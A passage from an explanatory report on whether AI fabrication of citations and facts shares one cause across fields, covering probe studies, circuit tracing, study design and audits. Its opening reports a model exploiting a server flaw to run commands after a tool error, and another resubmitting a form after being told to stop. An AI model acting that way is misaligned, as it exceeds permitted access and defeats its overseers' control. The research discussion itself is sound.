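But much of the persistence involved no fabrication. When a university's analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that let it run commands on the university's server, and used it to finish the calculation. This took considerable skill, but the model was wrong to get its result that way. A more capable model may be better at finding such workarounds, but if it also knows more, it should have fewer gaps to fill with inventions. The tip is an awkward example of persistence, because nothing in the published account suggests that Haiku had run into an obstacle.

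If guessing and ignoring restrictions came from the same tendency, models that guess more should also ignore more restrictions. Haiku doesn't fit that prediction well. It had a low guessing rate, but in another evaluation it submitted a form several times after Anthropic had told it to stop before the final step, apparently expecting one more confirmation page.

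## Whether errors in different fields share an internal mechanism

A model's output alone can't show whether an invented court case and an invented eyewitness have the same cause, though they may look like the same fault. Some researchers therefore study the calculations inside the model. If the same internal signal accompanied invented cases and invented clinical trials, that would be a reason to treat them as one problem.

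### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses a list of 4,096 numbers for each word or part of a word. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from the activations, such as whether the model's answer is wrong. The usual kind is linear, and Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, define it much like this:

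P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns from labelled examples, and w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far an answer's activations lie along it.

Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Below 0.5, the probe tends to score right answers higher than wrong ones.

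If a probe trained to detect a model's wrong answers about law also detects its wrong answers about medicine, something in the activations must accompany errors in both fields. That suggests a shared mechanism but doesn't prove one, because the probe might only be detecting rare names, which could be more common in hard questions in every field.

### Hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for the signal in individual neurons, the small units whose combined outputs form part of each layer's output. They asked six open models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, without abstaining. They then measured each neuron's contribution to its layer's output while the model was writing the answer, and trained a probe on these measurements. A penalty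 on the probe's weights pushed it to use few neurons, and it used fewer than one in 1,000. Gao and colleagues call the neurons in this set that pointed towards a wrong answer H-neurons.

They tested the probes trained on trivia on biomedical questions and on questions about nonexistent things, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap". The table gives the percentage of answers the probes classified correctly, with the result for the same number of randomly chosen neurons in brackets. Half of the answers were hallucinations, so guessing would score about 50%.

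| Model | Trivia | Biomedicine | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The probes lost some accuracy on biomedicine but stayed well above the random neurons, so part of the signal carries over from general knowledge to a professional field. Most of the probes did very well on nonexistent things, but random neurons also scored 80.9% in Mistral-7B, so that test may have been easy for some models.

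The trivia and biomedical results are probably better evidence about missing knowledge than about guessing. The model answered every question in the training set, so the two groups differ in whether it had the fact. The test with nonexistent things comes closer to measuring guessing, because the only good response there is to abstain.

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. Stronger activations generally made the models more compliant. The models more often accepted false premises (such as that cats have feathers), gave up correct answers when a user objected, and followed harmful instructions. The trend had exceptions and was steeper in the smaller models. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to give users what they ask for, even when that means saying something false. If so, fabrication would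 share a cause with these other failures. The same probes also worked on base models, which have not gone through post-training. This fits the statistical argument that guessing begins in pretraining.

Other experiments have not found that these neurons control factual errors. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, switched off the neurons they had identified in three models, and the share of wrong answers changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found that switching off such neurons in Gemma-3-4B lowered accuracy slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%. One would expect accuracy to rise if the neurons caused errors, but the test counts abstentions as wrong, and the model may have abstained more.

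### Six fields and six kinds of task

The Vaddis' main experiment tested whether the probes transfer between fields. They used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of six fields. They trained a probe on each field and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a field and 0.563 across fields. This means that, given a wrong answer and a right one, a probe ranked them correctly about 78% of the time in its own field and 56% of the time in another.

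| Field | What the model had to do | AUROC in the same field | Average AUROC in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer a trivia question in its own words | 0.861 | 0.589 |
| Law | Choose a case's holding from five options | 0.796 | 0.570 |
| Finance | Sort a sentence into one of three tones | 0.811 | 0.555 |
| Science | Choose one of four answers to a school question | 0.802 | 0.584 |
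| Morals | Make a two-way judgement about an action | 0.846 | 0.575 |
| Code | Say whether a program has a security flaw | 0.585 | 0.507 |

The Vaddis conclude that different fields involve different hallucination neurons, and that a hospital or a law firm would need a probe trained on its own field. The practical advice is sensible, but the explanation is less certain because the task changed whenever the field did. The models could invent something only when answering the trivia questions. Calling a neutral sentence about a company's profits "positive" is a classification mistake, which is unlike inventing a case such as *Varghese*.

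Task format may also explain the exceptions. Probes transferred best between law and science, with an AUROC of 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. The Vaddis suggest that both fields depend on structured reasoning, but the law and science tests were also the only two that were multiple-choice, so the probes may have learned something about choosing from a list.

Some probes did worse than chance in a new field. In Nemotron-4B, a probe trained on code scored 0.210 on morals, which the Vaddis take as a sign that the same neurons are associated with errors in one field and right answers in the other. But both tasks have two possible answers, so the probe may have detected which answer the model gave. If the model's errors were mostly "yes" on code and mostly "no" on morals, a probe that only detected "yes" would work on code and rank the moral answers backwards. The moral test for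 that model contained only 66 answers, and the probe had scored just 0.563 even on code.

Cavus and colleagues come closer to changing only the subject. They used trivia, biomedical questions and general questions from the web, all of which the model answers in its own words. In Gemma-3-4B, probes trained on one set and tested on another beat chance in all six pairings, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868. The probe trained on trivia did better on biomedicine (0.868) than on trivia (0.811). The trial was small, and because it counted abstentions as wrong, its probes may partly be detecting refusals.

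To be useful in practice, a probe that ranks answers well also needs a cut-off for which scores count as a warning. The biomedical probe ranked trivia answers better than chance, at 0.626, but its original cut-off sorted them no better than chance. A hospital using a probe from another field would need labelled medical answers to set a new cut-off, even if the underlying signal was the same.

No neuron appeared in the probes for all three of Cavus and colleagues' question sets, but the choice of neurons was partly arbitrary. If two neurons are nearly always active together, a sparse probe will keep one and drop the other, and a small change in the data can reverse the choice. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 were closely correlated with a neuron the probe left out. When the researchers repeated the selection on resampled data from the same question set, only about 45% to 69% of the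 neurons chosen in either of two runs appeared in both. Two fields could therefore share a signal even if their probes selected quite different neurons.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, confirm that the signal is spread widely. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on medical questions, and the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. In the medical model BioMistral-7B, 500 randomly chosen neurons scored 0.807, nearly matching the best probe's 0.808. The probes used activations from the end of the question, before the model had written any of its answer, so they must detect that the model is likely to answer wrongly rather than anything about the wording of a false answer.

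### The angles between probes

Researchers can compare the directions that two probes have learned instead of comparing lists of neurons. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal, or at right angles. It should be close to 1 if both probes learned the same signal and 0 if the signals have nothing in common.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether models had answered correctly on seven sets of questions, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Probes trained on general knowledge worked on one another's questions, but those trained on biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer.

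Training on more subjects did not solve the problem. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of the sets and tested it on the seventh, it did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh. A more complex probe did no better. They also could not reconstruct the seventh set's direction by combining the directions from the other six. They conclude that models have several "geometries of truth", each tied to a kind of task.

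The biology result conflicts with the findings of Gao and colleagues and of Cavus and colleagues, whose trivia probes did work on questions from the same biomedical source. The studies used different models and measured different parts of them. Poulis and colleagues show how much the choice of layer can matter. In Llama-3.1-8B, they trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." At an early layer, the probe was almost perfect on these statements but ranked nearly every pair backwards when the statements contained "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. Testing only the early layer would have suggested that the model had no common signal for the two kinds of statement.

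### Why failed transfer does not rule out a shared signal

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model can contain both general and field-specific signals of truth. They wrote true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

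Probes trained on the five kinds of truth failed on sycophantic lies, scoring about 0.55 at detecting them. Ying and colleagues produced these lies by asking the model science and mathematics questions, then asking again as a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the expert's answer. But a single probe trained on all the sets together did well on every one, including the sycophantic lies.

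A probe trained in one field can fail in another even when the model has a general error signal. Suppose a model has three internal readings, each varying randomly with a standard deviation of 1. An error in law raises a shared reading by 1 and a law reading by 3. An error in medicine raises the shared reading by 1 and a medicine reading by 3. A probe trained only on law will rely mostly on the law reading, because it is the stronger clue. In medicine, the law reading is noise that obscures the change in the shared reading.

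| Probe | AUROC in law | AUROC in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on law | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Uses only the shared reading | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Trained on both fields | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trained on both fields, if errors did not affect the shared reading | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The law probe scored 0.59 in medicine, close to the Vaddis' average across fields, even though this model has a shared signal that a better-chosen probe could use. So when a probe fails to transfer, the model may still have a general signal that the probe did not find.

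Good results in both fields don't prove a shared mechanism either. As the last row shows, a probe trained on both law and medicine can do well by adding together two unrelated signals, even when errors in the two fields have nothing in common. Ying and colleagues' joint probe is therefore weaker evidence for a general signal than it first appears, and they suggest that the general directions may be combinations of specific ones. The transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence, because each of those probes was trained on only one kind. Transfer to a field left out of training is also better evidence. Azizian and colleagues got poor results on that test, but Ying and colleagues cite work in which training on more than 40 sets of questions produced probes that worked on new tasks.

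Ying and colleagues also looked for the two types of signal separately. They trained a probe on all their sets, removed its direction from the activations and trained another, repeating this until they had five general directions. After removing all five, they still found directions that worked on one set and were almost useless on the others.

They also offer a reason to distrust the angles. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations at each layer, but on these statements nearly all the variation lay in fewer than 100 dimensions. The thousands of others barely affect what a probe does, yet they all count towards an ordinary cosine, so two probes that rank answers alike can look nearly orthogonal. Ying and colleagues instead weighted each dimension by how much the activations varied along it:

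similarity = wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ · w_bᵀΣw_b)

Here wₐ and w_b are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Azizian and colleagues' angles may therefore exaggerate how different their probes were, but their finding that the probes transferred poorly does not depend on the angles.

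The two studies also measured different things. Ying and colleagues mostly used statements written by other people, and a model that has learned where Paris is can detect a false claim about its location. Azizian and colleagues tested the model's own answers, many of which were wrong, presumably because the model lacked the relevant fact. Fabrication is more like what Azizian and colleagues tested. A signal that marks statements contradicting learned facts across many subjects might not appear when a model invents a legal case it has no information about.

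A signal that predicts errors also need not cause them. Ying and colleagues shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations along several directions while it processed 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one field raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These small changes rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, and using only factual questions favoured directions learned from factual statements. Even so, the result is more consistent with separate causes in different fields than with one shared cause. A probe that works in every field might still help warn a pharmacist that an answer is doubtful.

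### What happens when a name is familiar

Researchers use probes to find signals that correlate with errors. Anthropic instead traced how a familiar name turns off Claude 3.5 Haiku's default of declining to answer. It tested this account by turning on the "known answer" signal when the model was asked about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't know. The model then quite consistently answered that he played chess.

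The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write, which is the same kind of mistake as attributing a real case to the wrong judge. It declined when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the signals for familiar names, and suppressing those signals strongly enough made the model decline to name a paper by him too.

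A single switch like this could misfire at different rates in different fields, depending on how familiar the names in each field are to the model. A lawyer's request that mentions the Montreal Convention and bankruptcy contains familiar terms, which might turn off the default even if the model knows no case that connects them. Nobody has traced the version of ChatGPT that Schwartz used, so this explanation of *Mata* is a guess.

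A similar switch may operate outside questions about names. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), an informal set of laboratory notes, researchers told the same model to act as a preschool pupil and asked for the square root of 27. The model normally answers correctly, but in this role it replied that it didn't know. The role had strengthened an "I don't know" signal, and a separate signal for hard problems also contributed to the reply.

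These accounts rest on a few short prompts. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's calculations and may introduce distortions. Researchers needed several hours to understand even a prompt of a few dozen words, so nobody could trace a 20-page brief this way. Anthropic has not shown that the switch that fails for a researcher's name also fails for a drug or a court case.

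### From small open models to the leading ones

Most of these results come from open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, because probing requires access to a model's activations, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not give outsiders for their leading models. The largest models studied have 70 billion parameters and date from 2024.

Larger models may share more between fields. On questions about nonexistent things, Gao and colleagues' probes scored 43.1% in the smaller Llama model and 96.7% in the larger one, and rose from 71.9% to 95.9% in the Gemma models, but they did slightly worse in the larger Mistral model than in the smaller one. Anthropic found that the proportion of internal features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. A model that reuses its concepts across languages might also reuse them across subjects,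 though languages aren't professional fields. The Vaddis found no steady trend with size among their five models, which is unsurprising given the narrow range of sizes, and they leave open whether models of 70 billion parameters or more would behave differently.

Post-training may matter as much as size. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B, but 0.62 in the chat version. Post-training had made the signals less alike, and developers of leading models do far more of it now than in 2024.

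Leading models also often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can change which neurons a probe selects. When the Vaddis told Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, to think step by step about the trivia questions, the number of selected neurons rose from 71 to 171. In Nemotron-4B it fell from 131 to 55. The probes worked about as well as before, with an average AUROC of 0.806 instead of 0.783. Leading models therefore probably also have some internal sign of their errors. It is much harder to infer from models this small whether that sign is the same for a wrong legal citation and a wrong drug dose.

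## How a study could tell a local problem from a general one

Outsiders can test the three views by varying what they ask a leading model and counting its errors, even though they can't inspect its activations. They have to change one thing at a time. If a lawyer asks about an obscure case without search and a doctor asks about a common drug with search, the requests differ in field, rarity and access to sources, and any of these could explain why one answer is better.

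### What each view predicts

| What changes while the rest stays fixed | Fabrication is a general fault | Fabrication depends on the field and the question | Incidents mostly reflect users and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Little difference in error rates | A clear difference | Incidents follow how closely people in each field check and report |
| Rarity of the fact | More errors on rare facts, by about the same factor in every field | A steeper rise in some fields than in others | No clear prediction |
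| Access to sources | Fewer errors in every field | A large gain in some fields and little in others | No clear prediction |
| Model | The same models guess most in every field | Models change places from field to field | Incidents change less than errors in drafts do |
| User's checking | Drafts stay the same | Drafts stay the same | Incidents rise or fall sharply |

The third view could be true alongside either of the others, so it needs its own test. A researcher could give the same ChatGPT drafts to two groups of lawyers and let only one group use a legal database.

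The first two views disagree most clearly about whether the field itself affects how often models make errors. Both allow for more errors on rare facts. If rarity explained the whole gap between law and medicine, that would show that fabrication depends on the question rather than on anything special about law.

### A matched study

A study could test ten models from several developers in law, medicine, finance and engineering. Each question would require one source that supports a given statement: a court decision, a clinical trial, a company filing or a technical standard. With only one source per answer, the error rate per citation would equal the error rate per answer, which would avoid the confusion between the two rates that makes existing studies hard to compare.

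Graders in every field sort answers into the same four categories: the model names a suitable source, names a real source that does not support the statement, invents a source, or abstains. The prompt says abstaining is acceptable. These categories separate what a model knows from how often it guesses, and invented sources from misused ones.

Each model answers every question without documents, then with a set of documents that includes the right source, and then with the same set after the researcher has removed that source. The last condition shows whether a model declines to answer when its search finds nothing useful. A model that fabricates answers only when it has no documents needs better access to sources, but search will not fix the problem if the model also fabricates when the right source is missing from the set.

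Matching the questions for rarity is harder. Some developers of open models publish their training text, so a researcher can count how often it mentions each fact. For other models, the best substitute is probably a count from a large public collection of web pages. Citation counts from courts and from scientists are less comparable, because a clinical trial with 50 citations may be mentioned on the web far more often than a court decision with 50 citations.

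Experts' impressions of difficulty are also a poor substitute. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard each question in several AI tests was for language models. According to *New Report*, a summary from NIST, the American standards agency that published their work, the difficulty labels that question writers had assigned to one science test were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 leading models. The chemistry questions in that test were especially hard for the models, but this could be because of the particular questions rather than the subject.

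The reference source used for checking must also cover each field equally well. Ovcharov's two Ukrainian databases gave very different hallucination rates for the same answers, and different results by area of law. Amazon Nova Pro averaged 46% on family law and 100% on constitutional law with the smaller database, but 100% on both with the larger one. The smaller database held few citations to the Family Code and no constitutional citations, and the checking program had accepted every constitutional citation without looking it up. The checking therefore created the large difference between the two fields.

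The closest existing test, by Jackson and colleagues, has no retrieval condition and does not match questions for rarity. The kinds of question also differ slightly between fields. Legal questions may ask about specific sections of a law, while questions in most other fields avoid details of particular publications. A gap between law and health could therefore come from the kind of question rather than the field.

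### How rarity can imitate a difference between fields

Here is an invented example. A model makes errors on 2% of questions about common facts and 20% of questions about rare ones, in both law and medicine. Half of the legal questions concern rare facts, but only a tenth of the medical ones do. With 1,000 questions in each field, the results would be:

| | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on common facts | 10 of 500 (2%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
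| Errors on rare facts | 100 of 500 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All errors | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |

The model looks almost three times as unreliable in law, although it is equally reliable in both fields on comparable questions. The mix of common and rare facts can even make the model look better in the field where it is worse. If the medical error rates were 3% on common facts and 30% on rare ones, the model would be worse at medicine than at law on both kinds, but its overall medical error rate would be 5.7%, about half the legal rate.

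The overall rates still matter to users, because a law firm whose questions have this mix will see errors in 11% of its answers, whatever the cause. But neither the hospital nor another law firm that mostly asks about leading cases could use that figure to estimate its own risk.

A gap that remains after matching facts by rarity is good evidence for a difference between fields only if the rarity counts are accurate. Suppose the researcher in the first example mislabels a fifth of the common facts as rare and a fifth of the rare ones as common. Among facts labelled common, the error rate would be 5.6% in law and 2.5% in medicine. Among those labelled rare, it would be 16.4% in law and 7.5% in medicine. Law would again look more than twice as bad, because more of its supposedly common facts are really rare.

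### Dividing the variation

With several models, fields and levels of rarity, a regression can estimate all the effects together. If p is the probability that an answer contains an invented source, the regression is:

log(p/(1 − p)) = constant + model + field + rarity + access + (model × field) + question

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a fabrication, and each term on the right is the amount one factor adds to it. The question term accounts for unmeasured reasons why some questions are harder than others. Without it, ten models' failures on one badly written legal question would count as ten separate signs that law is hard.

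In the invented example, a regression without the rarity term would estimate the odds of an error to be about 3.1 times as high for legal questions as for others. With the rarity term, the field would make no difference, and the odds would be about 12 times as high for rare facts as for common ones.

The model-by-field term, called an interaction, shows whether the ranking of models changes from one field to another. If it is close to zero, a model that fabricates more than other models in law also does so in medicine, and a buyer can learn something about one field from a test in another. If it is large, the buyer needs a test in each field. A large field term with no interaction would mean that one field is harder for every model.

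Whether an interaction appears can depend on the scale used to compare error rates. Suppose a cautious model makes errors on 1% of medical questions and 2% of legal ones, and a reckless model on 10% and 20%. The gap is one percentage point for the cautious model and ten for the reckless one, but both models' legal error rates are double their medical ones. In log-odds the two gaps are nearly the same size, so the regression would show almost no interaction.

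Researchers already use such methods on other AI tests. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) fits a regression to 29,140 data points, then adds terms for the field and the model-by-field interaction to check whether its main result holds. The British government's AI Security Institute has a method called HiBayES for analysing results with several layers, such as repeated answers to one question, questions within a topic and topics within a field.

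*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found a large interaction between model and test. It analysed five models on four safety tests, with four versions of the software that surrounds a model. The interaction accounted for about 59% of the random variation, so a model's rank on one test was a poor guide to its rank on another. The paper also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the models' average scores reflected lasting differences between them. The estimate was 0.25, but with only five models the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88. Fan and colleagues' rankings in law, medicine and research agreed far more closely, though they concerned failed claims and included several versions of the same models.

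### How many questions it takes

A test with no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, a model would still answer 300 independent questions without an error about 5% of the time. Getting all 300 right therefore puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate near 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, so showing a rate below 0.1% would require about 3,000 questions without an error.

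Comparing two rates takes more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of questions per group is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Error rates to tell apart | Independent questions per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 5% and 7% | about 2,200 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

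As models improve, a study needs more questions to detect a difference in error rates between fields. It needs even more to detect that this difference varies from one model to another. Suppose one model errs on 5% of questions in both medicine and law, and another errs on 5% in medicine and 7% in law. If all the errors were independent, detecting that the gap differs between the models would take about 4,100 questions for each model in each field. Giving both models the same questions should reduce that number, because some questions are hard for both.

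Repeating the questions in a test does not replace adding new ones. Keller and colleagues distinguish a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Asking 100 legal questions 22 times each gives 2,200 answers and a precise estimate of the model's accuracy on those questions, but its accuracy on legal questions in general remains very uncertain.

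Citations from the same document are not independent either. If each document has m citations and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the sample has to be 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. With 20 citations per document and a correlation of 0.2, it has to be 4.8 times as large. Distinguishing an error rate of 5% from one of 7% would then take about 10,600 citations per group, from 530 documents.

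### Random audits of real documents

A controlled study can't show how many fabrications remain in finished work. To measure that, researchers have to draw a random sample of court filings or clinical notes, check each one in full and record which ones people wrote with AI. Random selection matters because known incidents are only those somebody happened to notice.

Nobody appears to have published such an audit of court filings. The closest study is Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026). They drew 200 federal complaints at random from a public archive for each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through a detector of AI-written text. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Shah and Levy left checking the citations for future work.

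Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls AI detection "a suspect research method". But the detector flagged only one of the 800 older complaints, which puts its false-alarm rate below about 0.6%. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain the 18%. This result doesn't measure how much AI-written text the detector misses, though. The archive also contains too few filings by people without lawyers, who account for most of the known incidents.

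The detector flagged only 36 complaints from 2026, too few to measure how often fabrication occurs. Even if a check of every citation in them found no fabrications, as many as 8% of such complaints could still contain one. At the 2026 rate of flagged complaints, an audit that needed 2,200 AI-drafted complaints would have to draw about 12,000 in total.

A study would also have to report errors per citation, not just per document. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined complaints by people without lawyers. Among complaints not written on standard forms, those flagged as AI-written had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 for unflagged ones from the same period. Even if both groups had the same error rate per citation, a flagged complaint would typically contain more errors than an unflagged one of the same length.

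Science has much larger audits. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, including a 10% random sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. They searched for each title in several databases. Some real titles are always missing, so they used the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the later increase above it. This corrects for gaps in the databases as long as the gaps stay about the same size.

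By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, an archive of drafts in law, the social sciences and the humanities. This sevenfold gap does not show that models fabricate more in those fields, because PubMed Central holds peer-reviewed papers, SSRN does not require peer review, and AI use also differs between the two. Within arXiv, an archive mainly of physics, mathematics and computer science, subfields with more signs of AI writing tended to have more unmatched references (correlation 0.44).

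Some results support the view that errors depend partly on who uses the model. On arXiv, last-named authors whose papers contained fake references had published 62% fewer earlier papers than those with similar papers that had none. Inexperienced authors may use AI more, or be less able to spot a fake title. Zhao and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they had no record of AI use and estimated it from the writing.

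Two audits of the same archive can produce very different rates. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares two audits of PubMed Central, one by Zhao and colleagues and one by Topaz's team. Topaz's team found 4,046 fabrications among 97.1 million references, or about 0.004%, which is roughly 65 times lower than Zhao and colleagues' 0.27%. Part of the difference is timing, since Topaz's figure is an average over a period that began in January 2023. Topaz's team also counted only references whose identifier led to a different work and whose title they could not find. As Practical Neurology points out, they estimated how many of their flags were correct but not how many fabrications they missed.

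Software can't yet do the checking alone. Badalova and Mayr tried five tools on 104 references, of which 71 were sound. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of the sound ones. If 1% of references in a real sample were bad and the tool performed the same way, only about 2% of the references it flagged would be bad. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, checked 464 suspicious references by hand and could confirm only 30 as hallucinated. One had a real title and the right venue but entirely wrong authors, an error that a search by title alone would have missed.

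Legal checking has similar limits. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors in Liu and colleagues' test, taking an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. An audit that relied on it would miss about one error in six and would still need people with access to commercial databases to identify the false alarms.

Clinical notes are easier to study in one respect, because a hospital that uses an AI scribe (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note) knows which notes came from AI. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, found that more than 80% of such notes had no significant errors, though a few had errors that could have caused serious harm. *Ambient AI in Medicine*, an article from Praxis EMR, which sells medical records software, reports that physicians assessed 356 of 7,545 notes in detail and found hallucinations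 in 11.5% and accidental omissions in 18%. If the 356 were a random sample, the 11.5% figure would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

A hospital could learn more by keeping the scribe's draft, the note the doctor signed and a recording of the visit, then checking the draft and the note against the recording. If 11.5% of drafts and 3% of signed notes contained a hallucination, the first figure would be the software's hallucination rate, and the drop to 3% would mean that doctors had corrected about three quarters of the affected notes.
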